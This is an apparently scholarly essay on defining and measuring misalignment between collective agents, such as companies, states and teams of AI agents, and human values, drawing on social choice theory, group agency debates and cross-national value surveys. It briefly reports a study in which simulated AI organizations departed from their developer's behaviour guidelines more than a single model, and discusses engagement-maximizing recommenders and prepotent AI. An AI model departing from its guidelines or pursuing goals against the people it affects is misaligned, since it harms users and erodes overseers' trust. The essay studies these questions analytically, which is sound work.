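# Defining and measuring misalignment between collective agents and human values

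## What it means for a collective agent to be misaligned

A collective agent is a group, such as a company, a state or a team of AI programs, that people can usefully describe as pursuing goals. It is misaligned with some set of people when its goals, or the actions that follow from them, conflict with what those people value. Economists have long studied such conflicts between employers and workers, and between owners and managers. The word "misalignment" comes from research on artificial intelligence, where it usually describes a single AI system that does something its makers or users did not want. Some researchers now also apply it to groups and try to quantify the conflict.

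The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that social media AI was already misaligned with humanity, for instance because it spreads disinformation. Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen considered this too coarse in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, a 2023 workshop paper. Facebook's recommender, the software that chooses what each user sees, suits the company's shareholders because it raises the company's value. It may also suit the Russian operatives who use it to spread propaganda. An employee may welcome its effect on the company's value but dislike its effect on their own well-being as a user. Americans on the political right might call it misaligned because it subverts free speech, and those on the left because it amplifies disinformation, so a change that satisfied one camp could easily make matters worse for the other. The question becomes "aligned with whom, and on what?"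 One can ask the same about the company, since the recommender serves the company's goal.

### Agents, goals and values

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A goal summarizes what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, a driver who sees someone walk straight up to a crosswalk can predict their next move faster by inferring that they want to cross than by analyzing how their legs move. Whether something counts as an agent depends on context, so a robot can be an agent while it operates and just a piece of metal when someone recycles it.

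A preference ranks one outcome above another. A value is more general than a goal or a preference. It is a belief about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, and it can guide decisions in many domains. Since people hold many values and care about some more than others, measurements often use a value profile, which is a list of values with the weight that a person or group gives to each.

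A collective agent can have goals, preferences and values. A company funded by advertising may have the goal of keeping people on its site, prefer a design that holds them for forty minutes to one that holds them for thirty, and value growth more than privacy. A state may have the goal of cutting road deaths, prefer a lower speed limit to shorter journeys, and value safety more than convenience. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated consultancy in which language models played managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another. One of the team's jobs was to plan how a regional bank could increase its market presence and profit margins. The team would show a preference by choosing the more profitable of two plans, and a value by turning down discriminatory plans across many jobs. Shen and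 colleagues use the term "AI organization" for a team like this, whose agents have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) requires a collective agent to have something that works as beliefs about how things are, something that works as goals, and a capacity to act on both. Firms, courts and states meet these conditions. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not, and List would also exclude workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents. A group can still be a collective agent when its members disagree deeply about its direction. Philosophers dispute whether groups have goals literally or only "as if", a view found in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), but measurement can start if it is useful to treat the group as having goals.

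### Misalignment as a property of one system

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of alignment were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none. Part of the problem is that many uses of the word leave out either what is to be aligned or what it should be aligned to. Both are needed because alignment is a relation between two things, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*.

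Describing a system as simply aligned or misaligned makes it easy to overlook whose intentions or values it is being compared with. According to Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, most earlier work treated misalignment as a global trait of a system, often a binary one. Current policy documents keep much of this approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the working definition behind much research as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still largely cannot tell what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Whether a system counts as misaligned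 can therefore depend on whose intentions are considered. If Facebook intended its recommender to hold people's attention, and it does, the recommender is aligned with Facebook's intentions but may be misaligned with society's.

A yes-or-no property also needs a threshold. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) draw the line between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned" at human survival. Their definition covers only what they call prepotent AI, meaning technology whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of humans could then stop. Such a system is misaligned if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, so this threshold lets Critch and Krueger set aside the difficulty of defining alignment with a divided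 humanity. But the definition does not apply to Facebook's recommender, which is not prepotent, or to ordinary misconduct by companies and states. Critch and Krueger accept that another threshold might make more sense in other contexts.

### The operator and everyone else

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

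One of Korinek and Balwit's examples is close to the Facebook case. A developer named Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network, and it sharply increases political polarization. If Mark finds out and does not change course, the system has achieved the goal he gave it but is socially misaligned. If he is dismayed, Korinek and Balwit also count a failure of direct alignment, because the goal he gave it was narrower than what he wanted. The software and the polarization can be the same in both versions, so an outsider needs evidence of Mark's wishes to classify the failure. This is difficult with one developer and more difficult with a company whose executives, engineers and shareholders may have wanted different things.

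On this account, the recommender in the opening example is directly aligned, at least if the company wants what its shareholders want, and socially misaligned if the harm to users and public debate outweighs the benefits. An AI can cause harm and still be socially aligned. A firm that wins customers from a rival imposes a large loss on it, but society's norms permit competition, so Korinek and Balwit count the firm's AI as socially aligned as long as it stays within those norms.

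The weak point of Korinek and Balwit's definition is its reliance on "the goals of society". They first imagine a society with a complete ranking of all the options, then concede that no general method can derive one from the preferences of many individuals. They therefore use a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons on which people broadly agree. A system violates social alignment when its choices contradict that ranking. This is a sensible approach, but it covers only part of the Facebook case. People broadly agree that a company should not actively discriminate against minorities, but they disagree about how much speech a platform should remove, so the definition cannot be used to judge that choice.

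### Misalignment between principals and agents

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from the economics of delegation. A principal hands a task to an agent, as shareholders do to managers and citizens to their representatives, and the agent may then act against the principal's interests. With AI, LaCroix argues, the problem can arise when the system's objective departs from what the principal really wants, or when principal and agent do not have the same information. LaCroix then separates three axes along which things go wrong:

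- **Objectives:** how well the system's formal target captures the principal's true goal.
- **Information:** how far people can observe, understand and verify what the system does.
- **Principals:** whose goals count, from the developers and companies behind a system to the people it affects.

Predictive policing shows how several causes of misalignment can interact. Its purported goal is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which are a better record of where police went than of where crimes happened. More patrols then produce more arrests, which lead the software to direct more patrols to the same neighbourhoods. Residents of these neighbourhoods have the least access to the system and the least power to correct it.

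The axes identify different complaints about the recommender: engagement is a poor proxy for what users want, users cannot inspect how the system ranks posts, and the company gains from hours that users may regret. LaCroix would call the recommender aligned relative to shareholders and misaligned relative to many users, and would say there is no further fact about whether it is aligned overall. On this view, it is better to ask whether the recommender is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be sacrificed to achieve that.

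This account fits collective agents well, since the economics it draws on was developed to study companies and governments. But its information axis complicates measurement. LaCroix holds that a system with a perfectly specified objective can still fail to be aligned because nobody can effectively monitor it. By that standard, a recommender that served its users faithfully but in secret would have an alignment problem. It would be hard to trust, but secrecy seems better described as a reason to expect a gap, or to miss one, than as part of the gap itself. A score that combined the two would be hard to interpret.

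### Misalignment as conflict within a population

Kierans and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of a group rather than a single AI system. The group can include both people and AI systems, and the workshop paper also covers corporations and nation-states. They define misalignment as the degree of conflict among the members' goals, expressed as the probability that two members chosen at random hold conflicting goals. They calculate it separately for each problem area, which is a domain of decisions, such as grocery shopping or road safety, in which each agent may hold a goal. Two agents' goals can therefore agree in one area and conflict in another. For example, an employee may be happy with what a recommender does for the company's value but unhappy with how it affects them personally.

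Under this definition, the whole population of shareholders, propagandists, users and software is misaligned in the Facebook case, not the recommender alone. The misalignment is probably greater over political content than over, say, whether the site should load quickly. This describes the dispute more fairly than calling only the recommender misaligned. But people usually want the word to assign blame, and a measure of the population's misalignment isn't enough for that. It rises when users start to disagree more with one another, even if the company has changed nothing. Measuring how far one company conflicts with the people around it requires holding the company fixed and comparing it with them.

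### The choices behind any measure

Putting a number on a collective agent's misalignment requires several decisions that cannot be made from data alone. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three in the design of AI systems that take their ethics from society: whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the process, because the way they set up the process determines how it handles them. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Measuring a collective agent's misalignment requires the same three decisions, plus a choice of which agent and what kind of conduct to examine.

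A judgment of misalignment depends on which agent we assess. Facebook's recommender and the company that runs it are different agents, and one could be better aligned than the other. The choice matters even when both agents use the same model. Shen and colleagues found that teams built from a model followed its developer's guidelines less closely than the model did alone.

Measuring misalignment requires choosing whose values to measure against, a group this report calls the reference population. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car. Its passengers may want to arrive sooner, while almost everybody else is better off if the car saves energy, and one study that Baum cites found a 13% variation in energy use per mile depending on the car's programming. A car that learned its values from its passengers would look well aligned to them but badly aligned to everyone else. Shen and colleagues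 avoid choosing a population by using a behaviour specification, a developer's published statement of how its model should act, and counting departures from it as misalignment. They state that this does not measure ethics in any broader sense. It gives them a fixed standard, but it substitutes a company's document for the public's values.

Whether a collective agent is misaligned depends on which decisions are considered. A government may do what its citizens want on road safety but defy them on taxation, and an average of the two would not accurately describe its alignment on either.

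Whether a collective agent seems misaligned depends partly on what counts as evidence of people's values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and their values. For a recommender, these can differ widely. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning reveals a preference for scrolling, but might say in a survey that they would rather have slept, and a doctor might agree. Gabriel gives several reasons for not taking behaviour at face value, including addiction and the tendency of people with few opportunities to want less. An engagement-driven recommender will look best when judged by clicks, which are also the evidence its owner has most of. Evidence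 of the agent's own goals can conflict too, since a company's mission statement and its spending may suggest different ones.

Measuring misalignment requires a rule for comparing a collective agent with human values. The rule can set a threshold, as Critch and Krueger do, calculate a chance of conflict, or measure the distance between two value profiles. LaCroix doubts that any rule will work once objectives are complex. LaCroix argues that designers could use a reliable measure of the gap between a system's target and people's true goals to build a better target, and that they have no such measure for complex social tasks. This argument seems too strong. A survey can show that a government is ignoring its citizens' wishes on some matter without showing how to write those wishes into a formal objective. The argument is strong against a single score for everything people care about, but much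 weaker against a score for one agent, one reference population and one kind of decision.

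## How a group can have goals its members do not share

Measuring the conflict between a company and the people around it requires first identifying the company's goal. Researchers can ask a person directly, but for a company they can ask the chief executive, poll the staff or look at what the company does, and the answers may differ. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest and consistent, because a group's decisions depend on how it combines its members' opinions as well as on the opinions themselves.

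### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a company's board has three directors, A, B and C, who must decide whether to withdraw a product. All three agree that they should withdraw it if and only if the product is harmful and the company must withdraw harmful products. A accepts both claims. B thinks the product is harmful but that harmful products need only a warning label. C thinks the company must withdraw harmful products but that this one is safe.

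| | The product is harmful | The company must withdraw harmful products | The company should withdraw this product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority positions contradict one another. If the board votes on the two claims and draws the conclusion from those results, it withdraws the product. If it votes directly on withdrawal, it keeps selling. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, or the doctrinal paradox. The directors' views are the same under both procedures, so a chair who is free to choose the procedure can choose the outcome. An outsider who knows every director's views still can't determine the board's position without knowing how the board votes.

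The procedure also affects any misalignment score. If customers want the product off the shelves, the board agrees with them under one procedure and conflicts with them under the other, even though its three members hold the same opinions in both cases.

One director in this example favours withdrawal, but a board can also reach a conclusion that none of its members accept. Suppose that withdrawal also requires the harm to be serious, and that each director rejects a different one of the three claims. Two of the three directors accept each claim, so a claim-by-claim vote leads the board to withdraw a product that every director would keep. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, gives a larger example. A hundred people check a batch of pencil sharpeners, and all agree that the batch is safe if and only if it passed all 100 safety tests. Each person is unconvinced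 by a different result, so 99 of them accept any given result, but nobody believes that the batch is safe. Pettigrew thinks it correct to say that the group believes it is safe. In general, if a conclusion requires all of n claims and each of n members rejects a different one, a fraction (n − 1)/n of the group accepts each claim and nobody accepts the conclusion.

Christian List and Philip Pettit made such cases central to *Group Agency* (2011), a book defending the view that groups can be agents in their own right. A group whose positions contradict one another has trouble acting on them. Formal results related to Arrow's theorem on combining rankings show that such contradictions can also arise under procedures other than majority voting. In general, a group cannot keep its positions rational if its position on each question depends only on what its members think about that question. Some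 positions have to depend on members' opinions about other questions, as the board's verdict does when it follows from votes on the two claims. The members' attitudes together still determine the group's, but List notes that in extreme cases no member holds the resulting position.

### What entitles us to attribute a goal to a group

The voting examples show that a group's position can differ from its members' opinions, but not that the position is a goal of the group rather than the output of a voting rule. List argues for the stronger claim by looking at how we explain what groups do. Economists model firms as rational actors with objectives, and scholars of international relations often modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players in the Cold War. If we cannot make sense of what firms and states do without attributing goals to them, we have a provisional justification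 for believing that they have goals, the same kind that physicists have for believing in gravity. It is provisional because a better theory might explain the same behaviour without goals, and it applies only to groups whose behaviour we can explain better by attributing goals to them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a related test, on which something counts as an agent if its behaviour is "usefully and voluminously predictable" when we treat it as one. Dennett holds that being an agent just means passing this test, whereas List takes passing it to be only good evidence that the group really has states that work as beliefs and goals. The difference matters when two goals predict a company's behaviour equally well. It is hard to see what would make one of them the real goal on Dennett's view, while List's view allows that one may be wrong and that the company's records and procedures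 might reveal which.

People also use phrases like "what the company wants" for different things. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, separates them:

- An aggregate attitude is a summary of individual attitudes, such as "the current generation of teenagers likes Facebook". It depends on the rule used to summarize, and the group need not do anything because of it.
- A common attitude is one that every member holds, and that they are all aware of holding.
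- A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent.

A staff survey measures the aggregate attitude of a company's employees, but a misalignment score for the company must be based on the attitude of the company itself. The two may be the same, but this needs to be checked.

In the 2021 paper, List treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. This relies on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind or an agent is how its internal states work together, whatever it consists of, so brains, computers and organizations can all support agency. List also points out that people constitute a company, so their attitudes and actions determine the company's, whereas engineers only cause an AI system to exist. The system's goals can therefore depart from the engineers' goals without any voting paradox. A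 team of AI agents has something of both, since its members are programs and its organization is social, and three language models on a board could reproduce the table above exactly.

### The individualist reply

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig denies that groups are agents. He takes the statement that the US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation was constitutional to mean that there was such a ruling and that every justice then on the court, and nobody else, was an agent of it. He treats talk about what the court did as shorthand for what its members did under rules that enough people accept.

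Bratman's *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, a review of Ludwig's 2017 book of the same name, sets out the main argument against institutional agency. An intention makes sense only within a large web of beliefs, desires and other attitudes that together explain what an agent does. Institutions lack such a web, since a committee's mind, as Ludwig puts it, can be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". Institutions therefore have no intentions, and without intentions they cannot be agents.

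List and Pettit deny that institutions always lack a web of connected positions, and their main evidence is the discursive dilemma. A board that wants to avoid contradicting itself has to check each new decision against the claims and policies it has already accepted. After some years it will have a body of connected positions that explains much of its conduct. Bratman suspects that Ludwig's standard is wrong, since institutions may be a different kind of agent that needs less of a web than a person does. He later defended institutional agency on similarly modest foundations. Brown, in *Bratman on institutional agency*, replies that these foundations cannot explain how an institution has evidence and beliefs, or acts for reasons, and favours a more robust realism. The dispute is still open. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks again whether groups really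 exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with Michael Tomasello's research on how human morality evolved.

The individualist seems to be right about explanation when the group is a board of three. Anyone who knows the directors' opinions and the voting procedure can predict the decision, and adding that "the board wants to withdraw the product" does not improve the prediction. But nobody has that information about a company with a hundred thousand employees, so attributing a goal to the company is often the only practical way to predict what it will do.

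Even if Ludwig's conclusion is right, one could still measure a company's goals by restating each claim about them as a claim about its members' plans and the rules they follow. The result would then depend on who the members are. Ludwig proposes that a corporation's members are its shareholders, so what the corporation does is what they do, and managers without shares are not directly among the agents. Bratman finds this odd. Under Ludwig's proposal, someone who inherited a few shares and never votes would seem to be a better guide to the company's goals than the salaried manager who sets its prices.

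Ludwig also requires members to accept their roles, which for him includes intending the institution to work as it does. Bratman objects with the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's example of a judge who does the job only for the pay. On Ludwig's account, the judge would not be a member of the state, although the state acts partly through the judge's rulings. List's account avoids both problems because it allows a person to help produce a group's action without sharing, or even knowing, the group's goal.

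### Three sources of evidence

Evidence about a group's goals comes mainly from its official statements, its members' attitudes and its conduct.

Official statements are public and easy to collect, and they commit the group when an authorized spokesperson makes them. But companies have obvious reasons to announce kinder goals than the ones they pursue, for instance in mission statements, and how well their stated values match their practice is an empirical question. The law can also lead companies to appear more devoted to shareholders than they are. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) reviews American court decisions on what directors owe to shareholders. Directors may look after employees, customers and the environment, but they must be able to justify this by the long-term value to shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware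 court ruled against the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, because they had protected the company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay. Directors who care about their users for the users' own sake therefore have a reason to record in board minutes that they are serving shareholders.

Members' attitudes can mislead because it is often unclear which members to ask. In Pettigrew's examples, "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" summarizes the opinions of Russians in general, while the statement that Russia expected milder German demands at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks in 1917 summarizes those of a few diplomats. With a company, one might ask shareholders, directors or staff. The results also depend on how large a majority one requires and, as with the pencil sharpeners, on whether one asks about a decision or the reasons for it. Pettigrew concludes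 that in many contexts people should stop ascribing beliefs to groups, because listeners often cannot tell which meaning the speaker intends. For measurement, it seems enough to publish the list of people asked, the question and the rule for combining the answers.

Even then, members may not answer truthfully. List describes how someone whose favourite of three options has no chance of winning may report their second choice to block the third. Honest answers may also reveal little about the group's goals. If most of a court's judges say they work for the salary, that does not mean the court's goal is to pay judges.

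Conduct is the evidence that fits List's argument most directly, and it is harder to fake than a statement. Its main weakness is that several goals can explain the same conduct. Kuipers suggests that a long-lived corporation with large investments in farmland or coastal property could justify heavy spending on climate change on purely financial grounds. An observer could not tell from the spending alone whether the company cared about the climate or about its land. They would need a case where the two goals would lead to different conduct, such as what the company did after it had sold the land.

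A group's conduct reflects its competence as well as its goals. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, and a commentator described it as sloppy from top to bottom. List uses the case to argue that companies themselves can bear responsibility, but it also shows how conduct can mislead an observer about a group's goals. An observer who assumed that the company was competent would infer that it placed little value on passengers' lives, but a company that sincerely wanted safe crossings could have had the same procedures because it was sloppy.

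Defining a company's goal as whatever best explains its conduct risks circularity, because its conduct could then never fall short of its goal. To avoid this, researchers can infer the goal from some decisions and then check how well it predicts others.

The three sources can all conflict over a single decision. Suppose the board of A, B and C voted two to one to adopt a policy of withdrawing harmful products and two to one that this product is harmful, then voted directly to keep selling it. Judging by the published policy, the company seems to put safety first. A poll of the directors shows that two out of three oppose withdrawal. Judging by the sales records, the company seems to put revenue before its own policy, but no director puts revenue before the policy: A would withdraw the product, B never accepted the policy, and C thinks it does not apply.

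It matters most to customers that the product is still on sale, so conduct seems the best single source for a misalignment score. Someone who wants to change the company's behaviour also needs the other two sources. Evidence of harm that convinced C would change the result, while a campaign for a written safety policy would achieve nothing, because the company already has one.

### Corporations as misaligned artificial agents

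If companies are agents whose goals can differ from those of everyone in them, the world may already contain misaligned artificial agents. Kuipers, a computer scientist, made much of the case for this in 2012, though without using the word "misaligned". He considered the risk of a robot takeover very small and thought people had overlooked the artificial agents that already exist.

Kuipers starts from a standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Corporations do both. They also hold knowledge, in databases and in the minds of their staff, and draw inferences through business procedures. A tiny company may be indistinguishable from its founders, but a large one is a separate agent. As evidence, Kuipers points out that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which it could not have done if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent.

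Jobs's firing shows that Apple was distinct from him, but not that it was anything more than the people who removed him. Ludwig could say that those people did the firing. Kuipers anticipates this objection and replies that the firing may well have resulted from office politics, but that such politics is how a corporation makes decisions, much as competition between neurons is how a brain makes them.

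A for-profit corporation's basic goal is usually to increase shareholder value. Corporations that accumulate and protect wealth also tend to outlast their competitors, and this selection gives corporations a drive to survive, whether or not their founders intended it. They can outlive any human, and they cannot feel the shame or guilt through which social pressure keeps people from doing everything the law allows. On this argument, a corporation can become a powerful agent that treats people as instruments or obstacles, which is also a common worry about AI.

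However, Kuipers does not think corporations have to be like this. Lawyers often quote a 1919 ruling, *Dodge v. Ford*, that a business exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. But in the 1985 *Unocal* case, a Delaware court let directors who were resisting a takeover consider the effects on creditors, customers, employees and the community. A year later, in *Revlon*, the court held that once a company's sale is inevitable, the board must get shareholders the best price. So the goals a board may lawfully pursue can change within the life of one company. If Kuipers is right, establishing that a company is misaligned requires looking at what it does, not just pointing out that it is a company.

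Critics of the analogy mostly object to a more specific claim, that corporations are already superintelligences, meaning agents that far outperform humans at almost all intellectual work. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that corporations are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and Garry Kasparov won his chess game against "the World". Corporate strategy seems to be more like Go than like designing aircraft, so companies are often worse at it than their smartest employee. A company also cannot think faster than its staff or redesign their brains.

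These objections concern capability. They are good reasons not to infer from our experience with companies that we could manage a superintelligence, but they do not show that companies' goals agree with anyone's. The goals of a small, badly run tobacco company can conflict with its customers' interests as much as those of a large, efficient one, although the small company will do less damage.

The objection that corporations consist of people is about what those people value. Arbital contrasts corporations with a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that would turn everything, including humanity, into paperclips because that is its only goal. Tobacco companies have sometimes acted psychopathically towards outsiders, but even their staff would balk at a plan to destroy humanity. Companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their executives, directors, employees and shareholders.

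This probably rules out the most extreme goals, but it still allows a great deal of misalignment. It mainly protects insiders, not customers or neighbours. It also depends on members noticing where the company is heading, which is harder when each has judged only part of the decision, as with the pencil sharpeners. Finally, it depends on the company having human members, and Kuipers imagines a financial corporation with no human workers or even shareholders. Experiments are needed to find out whether the members of an AI team would balk at a harmful plan.

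Arbital's entry also denies that corporations optimize one coherent objective. People inside them pull in different directions, and an executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal liability. Companies sometimes act as if they want to survive and sometimes as if their executives are lazy. This internal conflict wastes effort, which makes a company less effective at whatever it pursues. It also means there may be no single corporate goal to compare with what people want.

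Governments, rivals and public opinion also constrain companies, and much of this pressure falls on managers personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the company would get most of the benefit, but individuals would risk prison. Such pressure can keep a company's conduct acceptable without changing its goals. A measure of conflict based on conduct would then be low, but could rise sharply if enforcement weakened.

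For measurement, the lack of a coherent objective is the most serious of these objections. It counts against any score that assumes every company maximizes profit, but it is less of a problem for scores that take one problem area at a time. A company may have a clear pricing goal that everyone in it works towards, but no clear goal for its effect on the climate because two departments disagree about it. A score can compare the pricing goal with what customers want. It would be more accurate to record that the company has no settled climate goal than to pick one department's.

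## Why humanity has no single value profile

Once researchers have worked out what a company or state is pursuing, they need to compare it with people's values. A single value profile for humanity, usually the average of many people's survey answers, is easy to compute but may not match any one person's values. The phrase "human values" still suggests that there is one set of priorities, and that an agent's misalignment is just its distance from that set.

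### An average that nobody holds

Suppose each member of a population divides a total weight of 1 between liberty and security. Half of them give liberty 0.9 and security 0.1, and the other half do the reverse, so the average weight is 0.5 for each value. If this average represents the people's values, a state that weights liberty and security equally is at distance zero from them, even though it differs from every person by 0.4 on each value.

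The same state would also match the average of a population in which everybody weighted the two values equally, and there it would agree with everyone. A comparison with the average cannot tell these populations apart. To see what the comparison leaves out, take one value and let *a* be the agent's weight, *μ* the population's average weight, and *σ*² the variance of people's weights, which is their average squared distance from *μ*. Then:

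average squared distance between the agent and the people = (*a* − *μ*)² + *σ*²

In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4² = 0.16. The second term measures disagreement among the people themselves, so no change in the state's priorities can reduce it. Comparing the agent with the average captures only the first term.

The midpoint may still be a good choice. If the state adopted the first camp's profile, it would match that camp exactly and be 0.8 away from everyone else. The average distance across the population is 0.4 in both cases, as it is for any liberty weight from 0.1 to 0.9. The average squared distance is lower for the midpoint, at 0.16 against 0.32, because squaring penalizes large gaps more heavily. So whether the midpoint is better than one camp's profile depends on how much worse we think it is to be very far from some people than moderately far from everyone.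 Equal weights may well be the fairest policy, which is a matter for the rules that combine profiles, but they do not describe what anyone in this population values.

### How researchers survey values

Real populations are rarely this neat, so how far the average misleads depends on how much people actually differ. Much of the evidence comes from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) distinguishes ten broad values, which each person ranks by importance:

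- self-direction, stimulation and hedonism;
- achievement and power;
- security, conformity and tradition;
- benevolence, which is concern for the people close to us, and universalism, which extends that concern to everyone.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition, so the choice between liberty and security falls along one of the circle's two main lines of conflict. On the other line, power and achievement are opposite universalism and benevolence. People can pursue opposing values at different times or in different settings, but not in a single act.

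Respondents to Schwartz's original survey rate 56 or 57 items, such as honesty or wealth, as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale runs from −1, "opposed to my principles", to 7, "of supreme importance". Because most people rate most values as at least somewhat important, researchers usually compare each value's score with the others. In a later version, respondents read short descriptions of fictional people and rate how similar each person is to themselves. The European Social Survey includes 21 of these descriptions.

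The World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981, has covered more than 120 societies. Its questions are more varied. Respondents say how important religion, work and politics are in their lives, whether men make better political leaders than women, and how much confidence they have in the police. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews the debates over such surveys and cites a warning that the value scores built from this one can be meaningfully compared only between advanced post-industrial democracies. It reports stronger evidence that the portraits work similarly across countries.

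### Variation within and between countries

A value profile for each country could replace a single profile for humanity if people within each country largely agreed with one another. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, tested how far countries differ and how far their members agree, using three sets of data: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity was a good candidate for a value that members of a culture share with one another but not with other cultures.

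Schwartz later summarized the result as values varying much more within countries than between them. Suppose two equally large countries have average ratings of 4.0 and 4.4 for some value, and individual ratings in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Differences between the countries would then account for only about 4% of the total variance. A random person from the lower-rating country would rate the value higher than a random person from the other country about 39% of the time, so knowing someone's nationality would help only a little in predicting their rating.

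The finding led Schwartz, in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture*, to stop assuming that members of a culture share values. He treats culture as an unobserved system of norms that underlies a society's institutions and is external to individuals. On this view, a state's institutions can reflect priorities that many of its citizens do not hold, much as a board can reach a verdict that none of its directors accept. In a reply to Schwartz, Greenfield (2013) argues that communications technology such as the internet and the spread of formal education should have widened value differences within countries and narrowed those between them. National profiles may therefore have been more informative in the past. Wightman and colleagues cite other researchers who still defend nations as powerful cultural units, with a stronger effect than demographic differences or shared religion.

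A more recent analysis looks at disagreement question by question. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, calculated the Shannon entropy of answers to the latest completed wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Entropy measures how evenly answers spread over the available options. If *p*ₖ is the share of people who choose option *k*, then *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ. With three options it behaves like this:

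| Shares choosing each answer | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.64 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.03 |
| One third each | 1.10 |

In the United States, nearly half the survey questions had an entropy above 1.0. On a question with three options, that means no more than about 55% of respondents chose the same answer. Zhu and colleagues also found that religion, income or occupation predicted some answers much better than country did.

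This is good evidence that "American values" hides a lot of variety, but weaker evidence of conflict. Questions with more answer options can pass the 1.0 cut-off more easily. Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. If people spread evenly over 7, 8 and 9 on a ten-point scale, the entropy is 1.10, but if half choose 1 and half choose 10, it is only 0.69. The population split over liberty and security would also score 0.69, well below the cut-off, even though its members disagree sharply. Some of the survey's questions also aren't about values, such as how often robberies occur in the respondent's neighbourhood.

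Even people in the same narrow demographic group do not seem to share a single value profile. Zhu and colleagues trained a language model to predict people's answers from eleven facts about them, including country, age, religion, education and income. They first discarded cases in which people with identical facts gave different answers. The model still picked the right answer only 48.6% of the time, though some of its errors may come from its own limitations.

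One alternative to averaging is to count how many people have each kind of profile. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) criticizes the habit of describing a country by a "fictitious" average person, which makes sense only if its members' profiles resemble one another. The proposed method starts from ten ideal profiles, one for each of Schwartz's values. Someone who fits the stimulation type, for example, ranks stimulation first, then hedonism and self-direction, and puts security, conformity and tradition last. The method assigns each respondent to the type whose ranking correlates best with their own, or leaves them unclassified if no correlation reaches 0.5. It then describes the country by the share of people of each type. In the liberty and security example, this approach would record the two equal camps that the average conceals.

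### The case for shared values

Average value rankings, however, are similar across nations. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average rankings of the ten values in broad samples from 13 nations, then did the same for teachers in 56 nations and students in 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first, self-direction and universalism came next, and power ranked last. Of all the samples, 83% had rankings that correlated at 0.80 or more with the cross-national average.

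Schwartz and Bardi considered several reasons the shared ranking of values might be an illusion. The order hardly changed when they gave each region of the world equal weight. Thirty-nine language versions of the questionnaire, with different words for each value, produced similar rankings. Studies in about twenty countries had also linked answers on this survey to behaviour, including voting, purchases and choice of occupation, which suggests that people were not merely claiming to value honesty and kindness.

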